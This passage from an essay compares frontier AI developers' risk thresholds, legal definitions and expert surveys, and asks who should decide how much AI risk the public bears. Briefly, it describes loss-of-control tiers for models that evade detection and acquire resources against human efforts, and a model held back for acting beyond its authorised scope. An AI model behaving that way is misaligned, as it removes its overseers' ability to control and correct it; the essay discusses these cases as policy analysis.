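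In July Anthropic clarified that a steady pace would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. This makes sense for a threshold designed to detect runaway acceleration. But a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing it, and as discussed earlier, dependence alone can leave a society unable in practice to switch a system off.

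The weapons thresholds call for filters on what the model will answer, controls on who may use it, and security against theft. Misalignment calls mainly for an account of the risk in the Risk Reports. Automated research calls for the most measures, including ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and outside review.

None of these necessarily means a halt. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, but only while that lead lasts. It also promises a delay if all its competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe and Anthropic has yet to match them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations but does not commit to it.

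The stated reason is that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That could well be true, but the policy then lets the public's exposure to risk depend on what competitors do. Suppose the most reckless company's models carry a 2 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, and a rival's models add an independent 1 per cent. The rival is safer, but its models still raise the total to almost 3 per cent. OpenAI has a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if another company had already released a comparable one.

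OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching these thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

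Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. It also covers models that might use their reasoning to evade human control. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews the case for its safety before releasing it.

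### The thresholds in law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories set their own thresholds.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk by its size, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or escape from the control of the developer or user. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally set the figure at 100 people, but the legislature later amended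 the act to bring it closer to California's law.

These figures set how large a harm must be to count, but a risk threshold also needs a limit on how likely that harm may be. They also differ from the figures developers use for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the document OpenAI wrote for regulators uses 50 deaths and $1 billion.

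Under SB 53, large developers write and publish their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A developer that commits to less in its framework also has fewer ways to violate it. California's elected representatives have therefore agreed that developers should publish thresholds, but they have not agreed to any particular amount of risk. Similarly, the Dutch decree on conditional release recognised risk-assessment algorithms but did not settle which factors OxRec should count against someone.

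### Matching the thresholds to the four levels

| Level | Nearest threshold | What it measures | What it triggers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | None for a tool like OxRec; the weapons thresholds for a tool that could design pathogens | Help with making weapons | Filters, access controls and security | People whom a tool scores, detains or refuses a loan |
| Persuasive assistants | Harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, EU Code) | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour on a harmful scale | A safety review before release; assessment and mitigation under the Code | A slight lean across millions of ordinary conversations |
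| Agents holding resources | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings (Anthropic) | Access, autonomy and capacity for sabotage | An account of the risk in regular reports | Lawful decisions that people affected would reject |
| Systems beyond oversight | Automated research (Anthropic); Critical self-improvement and the top loss-of-control tier (OpenAI) | Pace of AI research; ability to evade control | Stronger security and monitoring, outside review, sometimes a delay | Whether the public agreed, and whether it could change its mind |

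A capability threshold could indicate when consent is needed without measuring consent itself. It would be an adequate warning if more capable systems always gave someone more power over people who had not agreed to it.

At the top of the table, the thresholds roughly track the levels. OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, avoids detection, and can acquire resources while people try to stop it. Such a system would fail nearly every test for treating its values as a product choice. The developers' threshold would be useful to anyone who thought the public should decide, if they learned in time that a model had reached it.

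The thresholds do not cover the lowest level at all. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whereas OxRec needs only a calculator. Even if the law covered OxRec, tens of thousands of wrong labels would not count as a single incident, because each one harms a different person separately. Tools like OxRec raise questions of consent because of where institutions use them. The EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses handle them better, because they cover courts, hiring, credit and public benefits regardless of how capable the software is.

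The thresholds only partly track the level at which agents hold resources. An agent that runs a property company and evicts every family on the first lawful day doesn't need to deceive its owner, so someone looking for sabotage would find nothing to worry about. SB 53 covers theft and extortion by an unsupervised model but not a legal eviction. Anthropic once had a threshold closer to this level, for autonomous replication and adaptation, which is roughly a system's ability to support itself with its own resources and copy itself. In October 2024 the company demoted it to a "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation, because it no longer thought that such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, required stronger safeguards. Anthropic's four current thresholds do not include it. The company may have been right about the danger, but an agent that can support itself raises questions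 about property and liability well before it can cause a catastrophe.

### How persuasion fell out of one framework and into others

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, included a persuasion category. Its Critical threshold was the ability to produce content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, when it published *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. Fortune reported that OpenAI would instead use its terms of service to restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and would monitor how people used its models.

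According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not qualify. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing. He accepts that much of the response to persuasion has to come from society, but does not think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

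Persuasion is clearly measurable, since researchers have measured it in tens of thousands of people. Whether it is severe and irreversible is less clear. Most of the effect of one conversation fades within months, which supports OpenAI's position, but a temporary effect could still decide an election, and a country cannot easily rerun one.

OpenAI's remedy works better against some kinds of persuasion than others. If a propagandist uses thousands of accounts to flood a country with false stories, monitoring might catch the campaign, whereas a test before release could not. But terms of service bind users, and the company does the monitoring, so neither would stop the model from leaning one way in its ordinary answers.

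By contrast, Google DeepMind's framework and the EU Code both include manipulation. DeepMind's level, which it describes as exploratory, covers a model that can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The Code covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. Such influence is also the main difficulty with relying on exit.

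Still, an assistant that shifted a country's opinion by one percentage point through accurate but slightly slanted summaries would probably fit neither description, because nobody would have planned the distortion and no single conversation would cause severe harm. OpenAI too has to address manipulation in Europe. Its Frontier Governance Framework calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it, though it sets three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

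### Do any of the frameworks examine values?

The thresholds mostly measure how much harm a system could do, not whether people share its values or agreed to them, with some exceptions. A model could reach OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold even if everyone admired its priorities, while one that offended most of the people it affects might not be capable enough to reach any threshold.

The clearest case is misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses it as a separate threat. The report makes a claim about ability, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also makes claims about what the models tend to do, arguing that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe misalignment running unnoticed through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely.

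So Anthropic examines its models' values, but it judges them by its own intentions. Its safeguards for automated research include a search for training data that conflicts with Claude's constitution. This could catch an accidental priority, like that of the boat that went in circles collecting points. It would not resolve the US Department of Defense's objection to values that Anthropic had chosen deliberately, or help the cyclist if a car's maker wanted the car to favour its passengers. In both cases, a system perfectly aligned with its maker's intentions would still have divergent values.

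The EU Code goes a little further by listing tendencies that signatories should consider as possible sources of large-scale risk. These include discriminatory bias, disregard for the law, power-seeking, and misalignment with human values (for example, disregard for fundamental rights). Fundamental rights are a better standard than a company's own document, because elected governments agreed to the EU charter that sets them out. But the Code has signatories define their risk tiers by capability, with tendencies as an optional addition, so a biased model with weak capabilities would not reach a tier.

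OpenAI mostly deals with values elsewhere, in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty, human agency and faithfulness to what people intend. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. One decision last autumn partly shows how far a model may depart from the Spec before OpenAI refuses to release it.

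### Two decisions about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A model at the Critical level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack by itself.

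OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen the company's monitoring, alignment and containment during training. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to all of the model's cyber abilities.

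The framework clearly affected what happened. OpenAI acted before it was certain, told the public promptly and restricted the dangerous abilities. But OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a release in less than four weeks, and reaching Critical, the highest threshold, did not prevent that release. The framework requires safeguards at that level, and OpenAI judges whether they are good enough.

If the restrictions are not good enough, the people most exposed are those who depend on computers that someone might attack. For example, a patient in a hospital in Portugal may benefit from Astra if defenders use it to repair the hospital's software, but she may be in danger if someone gets past the restrictions. In Hansson's terms, this could be part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. However, OpenAI made that judgement for her, and it had a commercial interest in the answer.

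OpenAI based its August conclusion on internal evaluations and expert assessments. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards. OpenAI says in the Frontier Governance Framework that it "may" seek input from outside experts and other stakeholders, but does not promise to.

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope that people had authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, discusses holding the model back and describes the internal bodies that review and oversee such decisions.

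OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra, which had crossed the highest capability threshold, but held back its successor because of how that model behaved. This is the best counterexample to the claim that developers look only at capability. However, the test was about obedience, so a version that always stayed within its authorised scope could have passed and still carried out instructions that were terrible for third parties.

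The developer did not need to consult the public before shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers had no right to the model and holding it back imposed no new risk on them. A chemical company likewise needs no one's permission to leave a plant unbuilt. But the developer could have used the same discretion to release the model, and the patient in Portugal would have had no more influence over that decision.

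### A threshold announced to investors

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not seem to meet the company's threshold for accelerating AI research, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, it told the American financial regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based the second statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

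Acting on an expectation is prudent, because a threshold for runaway progress isn't much use if the company waits to observe the progress. But testing any model on sale could not have shown an outsider whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the answer depended on the company's private forecasts.

Five days before the filing, METR, an outside evaluation organisation, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier.

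Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff, but kept the right to remove confidential information from what METR published. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged that it had removed a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check. He said that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable worry, and METR could at least disclose whether the missing material mattered to its conclusions. Still, the public has to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR is independent, but falls short of informed consent.

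### How independent reviewers rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest company (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median company | 18% |
| Lowest company (Cohere) | 8% |
| A company that adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 | 54% |
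| Defining a risk tolerance | Below 25% at every company |
| Having an executive risk officer | Median of 0%; 75% at Anthropic |

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, so none came close to stating clearly how much risk it accepts. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a company calls a risk acceptable without giving a probability, people can't tell whether they would accept it too.

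Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The researchers suggest that the frameworks are better understood as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account.

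The scores reflect what companies wrote rather than what they did, and scoring involves judgement. The paper first appeared in 2025, so Anthropic's score probably describes the policy it has since replaced. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. Even a perfect score would not show that the public had agreed to anything, because a company could state its tolerance precisely without asking anyone else.

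Accountability is even harder when the thresholds change. Anthropic changed its definition of automated research in April and July 2026 and its threshold for new weapons in May. It published a reason each time, which is good practice. Stelling and colleagues complain that outsiders can't distinguish learning from backsliding without such explanations. But the board approves the changes, in consultation with the trust. If a parliament had consented to the February version, a different version would have been in force by the summer.

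### Built for safety

Developers can reasonably answer much of this by saying that they designed the thresholds to prevent catastrophes, not to obtain consent. Anthropic (2026) introduced its rewritten policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In the policy, it says that other risks are important too, and that its usage rules and research on social effects deal with some of them. Adding every political and moral disagreement about AI could make a safety policy slower and vaguer, and distract people trying to stop someone from making a pathogen.

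Safeguards also shouldn't have to wait for the public's consent. A developer that finds its model can help make nerve gas should block those answers the same day, because nobody's consent is needed to make a system less dangerous to strangers. On this view, it is a mistake to criticise a capability threshold for ignoring consent, since its purpose is to detect dangerous capabilities.

The defence is convincing when companies are reducing risk, but less so when they are accepting the risk that remains. Anthropic commits to explaining in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and OpenAI documents why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. Whether a risk is worth running depends on who gets the benefits, who would be hurt and how much they mind. A company that makes this judgement makes it for everyone, which the smoke detector's manufacturer does not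 do.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most risk management standards call for communication and consultation throughout the process, alongside identifying and reducing risks. The paper leaves both out of its own review to keep the scope manageable. Consultation is not the same as consent, but its inclusion in these standards shows that safety experts in other fields do not regard outsiders' views as a distraction.

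Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties, rather than the companies themselves, to govern all the relevant developers. The third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

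## Who should set the line, and by what procedure?

Anthropic's suggestion that third parties should govern AI developers leaves open who those third parties would be. A regulator, a legislature, a panel of citizens and an international body would all qualify, but they differ in knowledge, interests and authority. Deciding how much risk everyone should bear is a value judgement, while checking whether a model exceeds that risk takes expertise, so the two tasks need different people.

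### What experts think

In autumn 2024, researchers from the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford asked experts about thresholds for advanced AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though only about 127 answered the questions on who should set thresholds.

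| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, people affected and others | 1.08 |

Respondents saw reason to distrust companies. They gave the survey's second-highest rating (1.54) to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, and they expected companies to play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They preferred that accredited outsiders check whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.28), but they were also fairly willing to let companies check their own systems (0.79). That willingness is a little surprising, because a company that would set a threshold in its own favour might also skew the test.

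Survey respondents also gave their views on whose advice should count. Academic and research institutions scored highest (1.43), followed by civil society, intergovernmental organisations, AI companies and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). The general public scored lowest (0.66). Some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason not to consult the public on technical questions, such as whether a model can design a virus, but people don't need the same expertise to help decide how much risk to run, so it is a poor reason to exclude them from that decision.

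Alongside the survey, a public consultation on an OECD website drew 45 people, at least three of whom had also taken the survey. Twelve of the 45 stressed expert assessment and eight stressed public consultation. Anyone could take part, but people who choose to comment on risk thresholds are not a representative sample of the public.

The survey is good evidence that informed people do not want companies to set thresholds alone. It is weaker evidence for panels, because nearly half the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain, and the statement about panels did not specify who would choose the members or how they would settle disagreements. A panel that included company representatives would retain some of the companies' conflict of interest, and its stakeholder members would be unelected.

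### One failure in a billion flight hours

In other dangerous industries, a regulator usually decides how much risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which sets the limit itself instead of leaving it to airlines or manufacturers such as Boeing. The agency requires failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

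Campos and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the risk tolerance for AI through democratically legitimate processes. Until regulators do so, they want developers to state a tolerance openly, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept. For example, a developer might set a 10 per cent limit on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

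American voters never directly approved the one-in-a-billion figure. Congress gave the agency its powers and can take them away, and people can challenge its rules in court. This is societal consent by delegation. It works well in aviation partly because passengers, pilots and people living under flight paths all want to prevent crashes, so hardly anyone disagrees about the values.

Copying the figure for AI would not work, because nobody could tell whether a developer had met it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a discussion that the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute held at an international summit in Paris in 2025. Participants pointed out that the most advanced systems are new, keep changing, serve many purposes, and have little history of incidents.

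A rough calculation shows how much history a regulator would need. Suppose it wants to establish from experience alone that a model has less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. If the chance were exactly 1 per cent, 300 years of use would still pass without a catastrophe about 5 per cent of the time, since

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

The regulator would therefore need about 300 years without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that the chance was lower. Ten similar models in use at once could accumulate those years in three decades, but developers replace their models every few months.

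Aviation regulators do not wait for a billion hours either, because engineers can measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If a plane has two independent hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A language model does not divide into parts with known failure rates. Its safeguards may share a weakness, and attackers search for such weaknesses, so multiplying the safeguards' failure rates could be badly misleading.

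Even the unit for measuring risk is a problem, because a rate that sounds very safe per conversation can still mean frequent catastrophes. At one catastrophe per billion conversations, a chatbot that held a billion conversations a day would cause one every day on average.

Some participants in Paris replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds. They were right at least about the value judgement, because a legislature can decide that a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is too high before anyone can measure that chance well. But it would also have to decide what happens while the estimates are poor. A developer might want permission to release a model unless someone shows that it is too dangerous, whereas the people at risk might want proof of safety first. Schuett and colleagues' respondents gave an average rating of 0.00 to a strict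 rule that a system exceeding a risk threshold may not be released, mainly because they did not trust current estimates.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on other people's. The researchers looked for principles that had support among groups that otherwise voted differently.

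The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic had written, but emphasized objectivity and making the chatbot accessible more. Anthropic trained a model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's showed less bias across nine social categories than the other and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In 2024 the company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

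In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge possible answers to questions on which people's values differ, and compared their judgements with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected others.

Both exercises were consultations. Participants had some influence, as the disability principle shows in Anthropic's case. But the companies chose the questions and the participants, and could reject any answer they disliked. The participants, like the people who answered the poll on superintelligence, had no mandate from anyone else.

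Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov think the problem is more basic and lies in the training methods themselves. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (MINT Research, 2025) argues that three leading methods fail to make morally controversial outputs politically legitimate: collecting moral judgements from a crowd, training a model on people's feedback, and training it on a written constitution. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these methods put values into a system but do not determine who chooses them. A parliament could write a model's constitution, and a committee of philosophers could supply the "crowd" feedback. This seems right, and it means that Anthropic could have used the same training method to carry out a public decision it had no power to overrule.

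### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promised to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator and to appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this work.

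*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common government auditor and no single way of testing models. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree standards among themselves. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), allows that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

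This is self-regulation. According to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*, Trump told reporters that the companies understand they "have to self-police". Although he is an elected president, his signature does not add the public's consent, because he used none of the powers that voters had given him, and citizens had no part in drafting the accord and cannot enforce it.

Outside auditors are an improvement if companies give them enough access, but their task is to check whether a company's controls operate "as intended", not whether the intended level of risk is acceptable. If a company intends to accept a 1 per cent yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack, and its controls achieve exactly that, an auditor could truthfully report that the controls operate as intended.

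The US government also examines some models itself. Newsday (2026) reports that an executive order in June set up a framework under which officials can spend up to a month before release vetting the most advanced systems for national security risks, if the developer agrees. The framework was still confidential on 9 September, when policy advocates sent the president ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asking him to publish it. Officials who answer to an elected government have a better claim to judge such risks than a company does, but voters cannot hold them to an unpublished standard. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed list of weapons tests might help an attacker, but officials could keep that list private and still publish how much risk they accept and who decides.

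### Well aligned but not legitimate

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a full-blown crisis of legitimacy if its developer chose its values without society's consent. He cites social media as a precedent. It let far more people publish and organise than before, but many of them still came to resent a handful of companies deciding what everyone could say and see.

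Abiri offers three principles for making such power acceptable. "Integration" means making the rules in institutions that people already regard as entitled to make them, such as legislatures, agencies or industry bodies that a regulator supervises. "Familiarity" means publishing the rules and the reasons for them in forms that people know how to use. "Contestation" means giving anyone seriously affected by a system's decision an impartial review within a fixed time, and a remedy if the decision was wrong.

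For OxRec, integration could have meant a Dutch regulation listing the thirteen facts the tool may count. Familiarity could have meant a page telling suspects in plain language how each fact affects the score. Contestation would have required someone outside the probation service who could order a new calculation. A suspect's lawyer might then have found the mixed-up formulas years before the inspectors did.

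Abiri reserves public rule-making for systems that significantly affect speech and visibility, people's access to opportunities, or legal and official decisions. For other systems, he thinks publication and registration may be enough.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. This differs from actually having the right, as one of his own examples shows. He cites experiments by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which putting a policy into law made Chinese respondents see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship and the law came without guaranteed rights or independent courts. People can evidently believe a power is rightful when nobody was entitled to hold it, which supports Stone and Mittelstadt's warning against inferring legitimacy from popularity.

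Abiri recognizes the danger of empty procedures. Meta's Oversight Board is a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. He thinks such a body can help justify how Meta moderates speech, but not its power to do so in the first place. When a citizens' panel proposes rules, he wants the institution receiving them to adopt them or publicly explain why it will not.

Philosophers have reached a similar position without relying on what people happen to believe. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral principles. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling apply this to two popular targets for alignment, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They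 think both targets leave too much undecided when a system affects several people at once, and have the wrong kind of justification because neither takes seriously the need to justify a system to the people it affects. In a talk on the paper, Gabriel (2025) said the proper target is principles that come out of a fair process.

On Gabriel and Keeling's account, the agent that evicts every family on the first lawful day seems to be misaligned if a fair process that included tenants would have produced a rule against such evictions. On the usual view, it is well aligned because it does exactly what its owner wants.

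Daniel Bashir objects that Gabriel mostly doesn't address who controls the process. The objection has some force, since Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, and a developer could run a process that looks fair while keeping the power to ignore the result. Gabriel and Keeling's argument supports societal consent only if the people affected, or their representatives, take part.

### Objections to asking everyone

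Himmelreich claims that AI creates no new need for legitimacy, but he also has other objections to democratising it. He thinks wider participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions and take a lot of time and money. These demands lead to injustices of their own, since a retired engineer can attend public meetings more easily than a nurse who works nights. The public can also overlook moral problems, and participation may be the wrong remedy for the injustices that led people to call for it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies and officials who already carry out collective decisions.

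These objections are strong against holding a public meeting about every system, but much weaker against societal consent, which people can give through representatives, including through better agencies. The Dutch case partly supports Himmelreich, since inspectors who enforced existing law did more for offenders than a citizens' assembly on algorithms probably would have. But participation duplicates existing institutions only where an institution already has the job, and no public body had to approve the release of GPT-6 Astra.

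Steingrüber and Baum raise the more basic difficulty that the procedure itself needs a justification. A vote assumes that everyone should count equally, and a discussion assumes that nobody should use threats. Some people affected might reject those assumptions. A devout person, for example, might want religious scholars to decide moral questions. If nobody can justify the procedure to him, it is unclear how its result could justify anything to him.

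One reply is that every alternative also assumes a rule about whose opinion counts, usually a worse one. If a developer decides, nobody outside the company gets a vote. An equal say at least favours nobody in advance, and the devout person can use his to argue for giving the scholars a larger role. This reply does not refute someone who rejects equality altogether. But the system will have some values whether or not he is persuaded, so somebody has to choose them.

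Their other worry is that people may agree on too little to guide a system. Nearly everyone might accept that an assistant should be honest and should not help with murder, but that does not settle how it should discuss abortion, or how long a property agent should wait for late rent. If the designers add the missing detail, they impose it on people who did not agree to it. Anthropic's experiment had this weakness because it looked for principles with support across opposing groups, which tends to leave out the ones that divide them.

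Limited agreement matters less where people have a choice. Different assistants can discuss abortion differently, provided users know what they are getting. Where one rule has to bind everyone, as with evictions, societies rely on people's agreement to accept the result of a vote, within limits that protect the losers. That agreement is much wider than agreement about the rule itself. Steingrüber and Baum themselves suggest combining the public and experts in some settings. For instance, ordinary people could identify the considerations that matter to them, and experts could then add any they missed.

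Some defenders of voting claim that it also produces better answers, citing Condorcet's jury theorem, which is about votes between a right and a wrong option. If each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. As Steingrüber and Baum note, the theorem assumes that voters judge independently and are more often right than wrong. Voters in a country that gets its facts from one assistant would not judge independently. If each voter were right only 45 per cent of the time, a larger electorate would make the majority more likely to be wrong. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. People who favour voting because nobody can be sure of the moral truth cannot comfortably rely on it.

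### Matching the body to the system

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the system and can act within hours | Profits from a favourable answer | Ordinary product choices; urgent safeguards on any system |
| Regulator | Can examine confidential evidence | May grow too close to the industry | Checking official tools and agents holding resources |
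| Legislature | Can bind everyone and be voted out | Slow, and covers one country | Powers of official tools and of agents; the largest risks |
| Citizens' panel | Has time to learn and no election to win | Nobody elected it | Rules for assistants; advice on the largest risks |
| International body | Can deal with effects across borders | Usually weak at enforcement | Systems that could escape oversight |

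For a narrow tool in a court or welfare office, the legislature should decide what the tool may consider and roughly how to weigh false positives against false negatives. A regulator can then check the software. Leaving both jobs to the vendor would repeat the problem with COMPAS.

The free-speech objection is a reason for more caution about letting legislatures set rules for persuasive assistants, and a citizens' panel could help. In 2016 Ireland formed an assembly of 99 citizens, chosen to reflect the population and chaired by a judge. It considered the country's near-total ban on abortion, heard from experts and campaigners, and recommended changing the constitution. Parliament then put the question to a referendum in 2018, and about 66 per cent voted for change. Nobody had elected the assembly's members, so its authority came from the referendum. A similar panel could propose rules on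 how assistants disclose a deliberate lean, and parliament would vote on them. Each developer would still be free to choose its assistant's lean.

Legislatures should decide whether AI agents may hold resources, because only legislatures can allow companies without managers or let software own a house. Regulators can handle the details, such as how much capital a company must hold, but the law should require them to consider tenants and neighbours as well as business partners.

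No single body in the table is adequate for systems that people might be unable to correct. Scientists and regulators would have to judge the evidence, and legislatures would have to decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking, though each legislature would represent only its own country.

### One country's vote

Congress cannot consent on behalf of the 96 per cent of people who live outside the United States. That limit matters a great deal for a system that could attack a hospital network in any country, but hardly at all for a tool that only American courts use.

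Abiri thinks no single global design could win recognition everywhere, because people trust different institutions. For models used worldwide, he suggests that a national or municipal forum could write the basic rules and other places could add their own. That should work well for values that can vary from place to place, such as how an assistant talks about alcohol, but not for the decision to build a system that might escape human control, because no country can keep out the consequences with a local rule.

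Governments have begun work on common limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27 countries and the European Union announced that they too would define such thresholds by the Paris summit in February 2025. The account of the Paris discussion nevertheless describes the talks there as the start of the process. Experts would like governments to go further, since Schuett and colleagues' respondents gave an average rating of 1.14 to making thresholds consistent across countries.

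A world vote would raise Steingrüber and Baum's question about procedure. If each country had one vote, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would count as much as India's 1.4 billion. If votes were allotted by population, India and China together would have more than a third of the votes, and Chinese citizens cannot choose the government that would cast theirs. Requiring every country to agree would let any one of them block a system that could save lives elsewhere.

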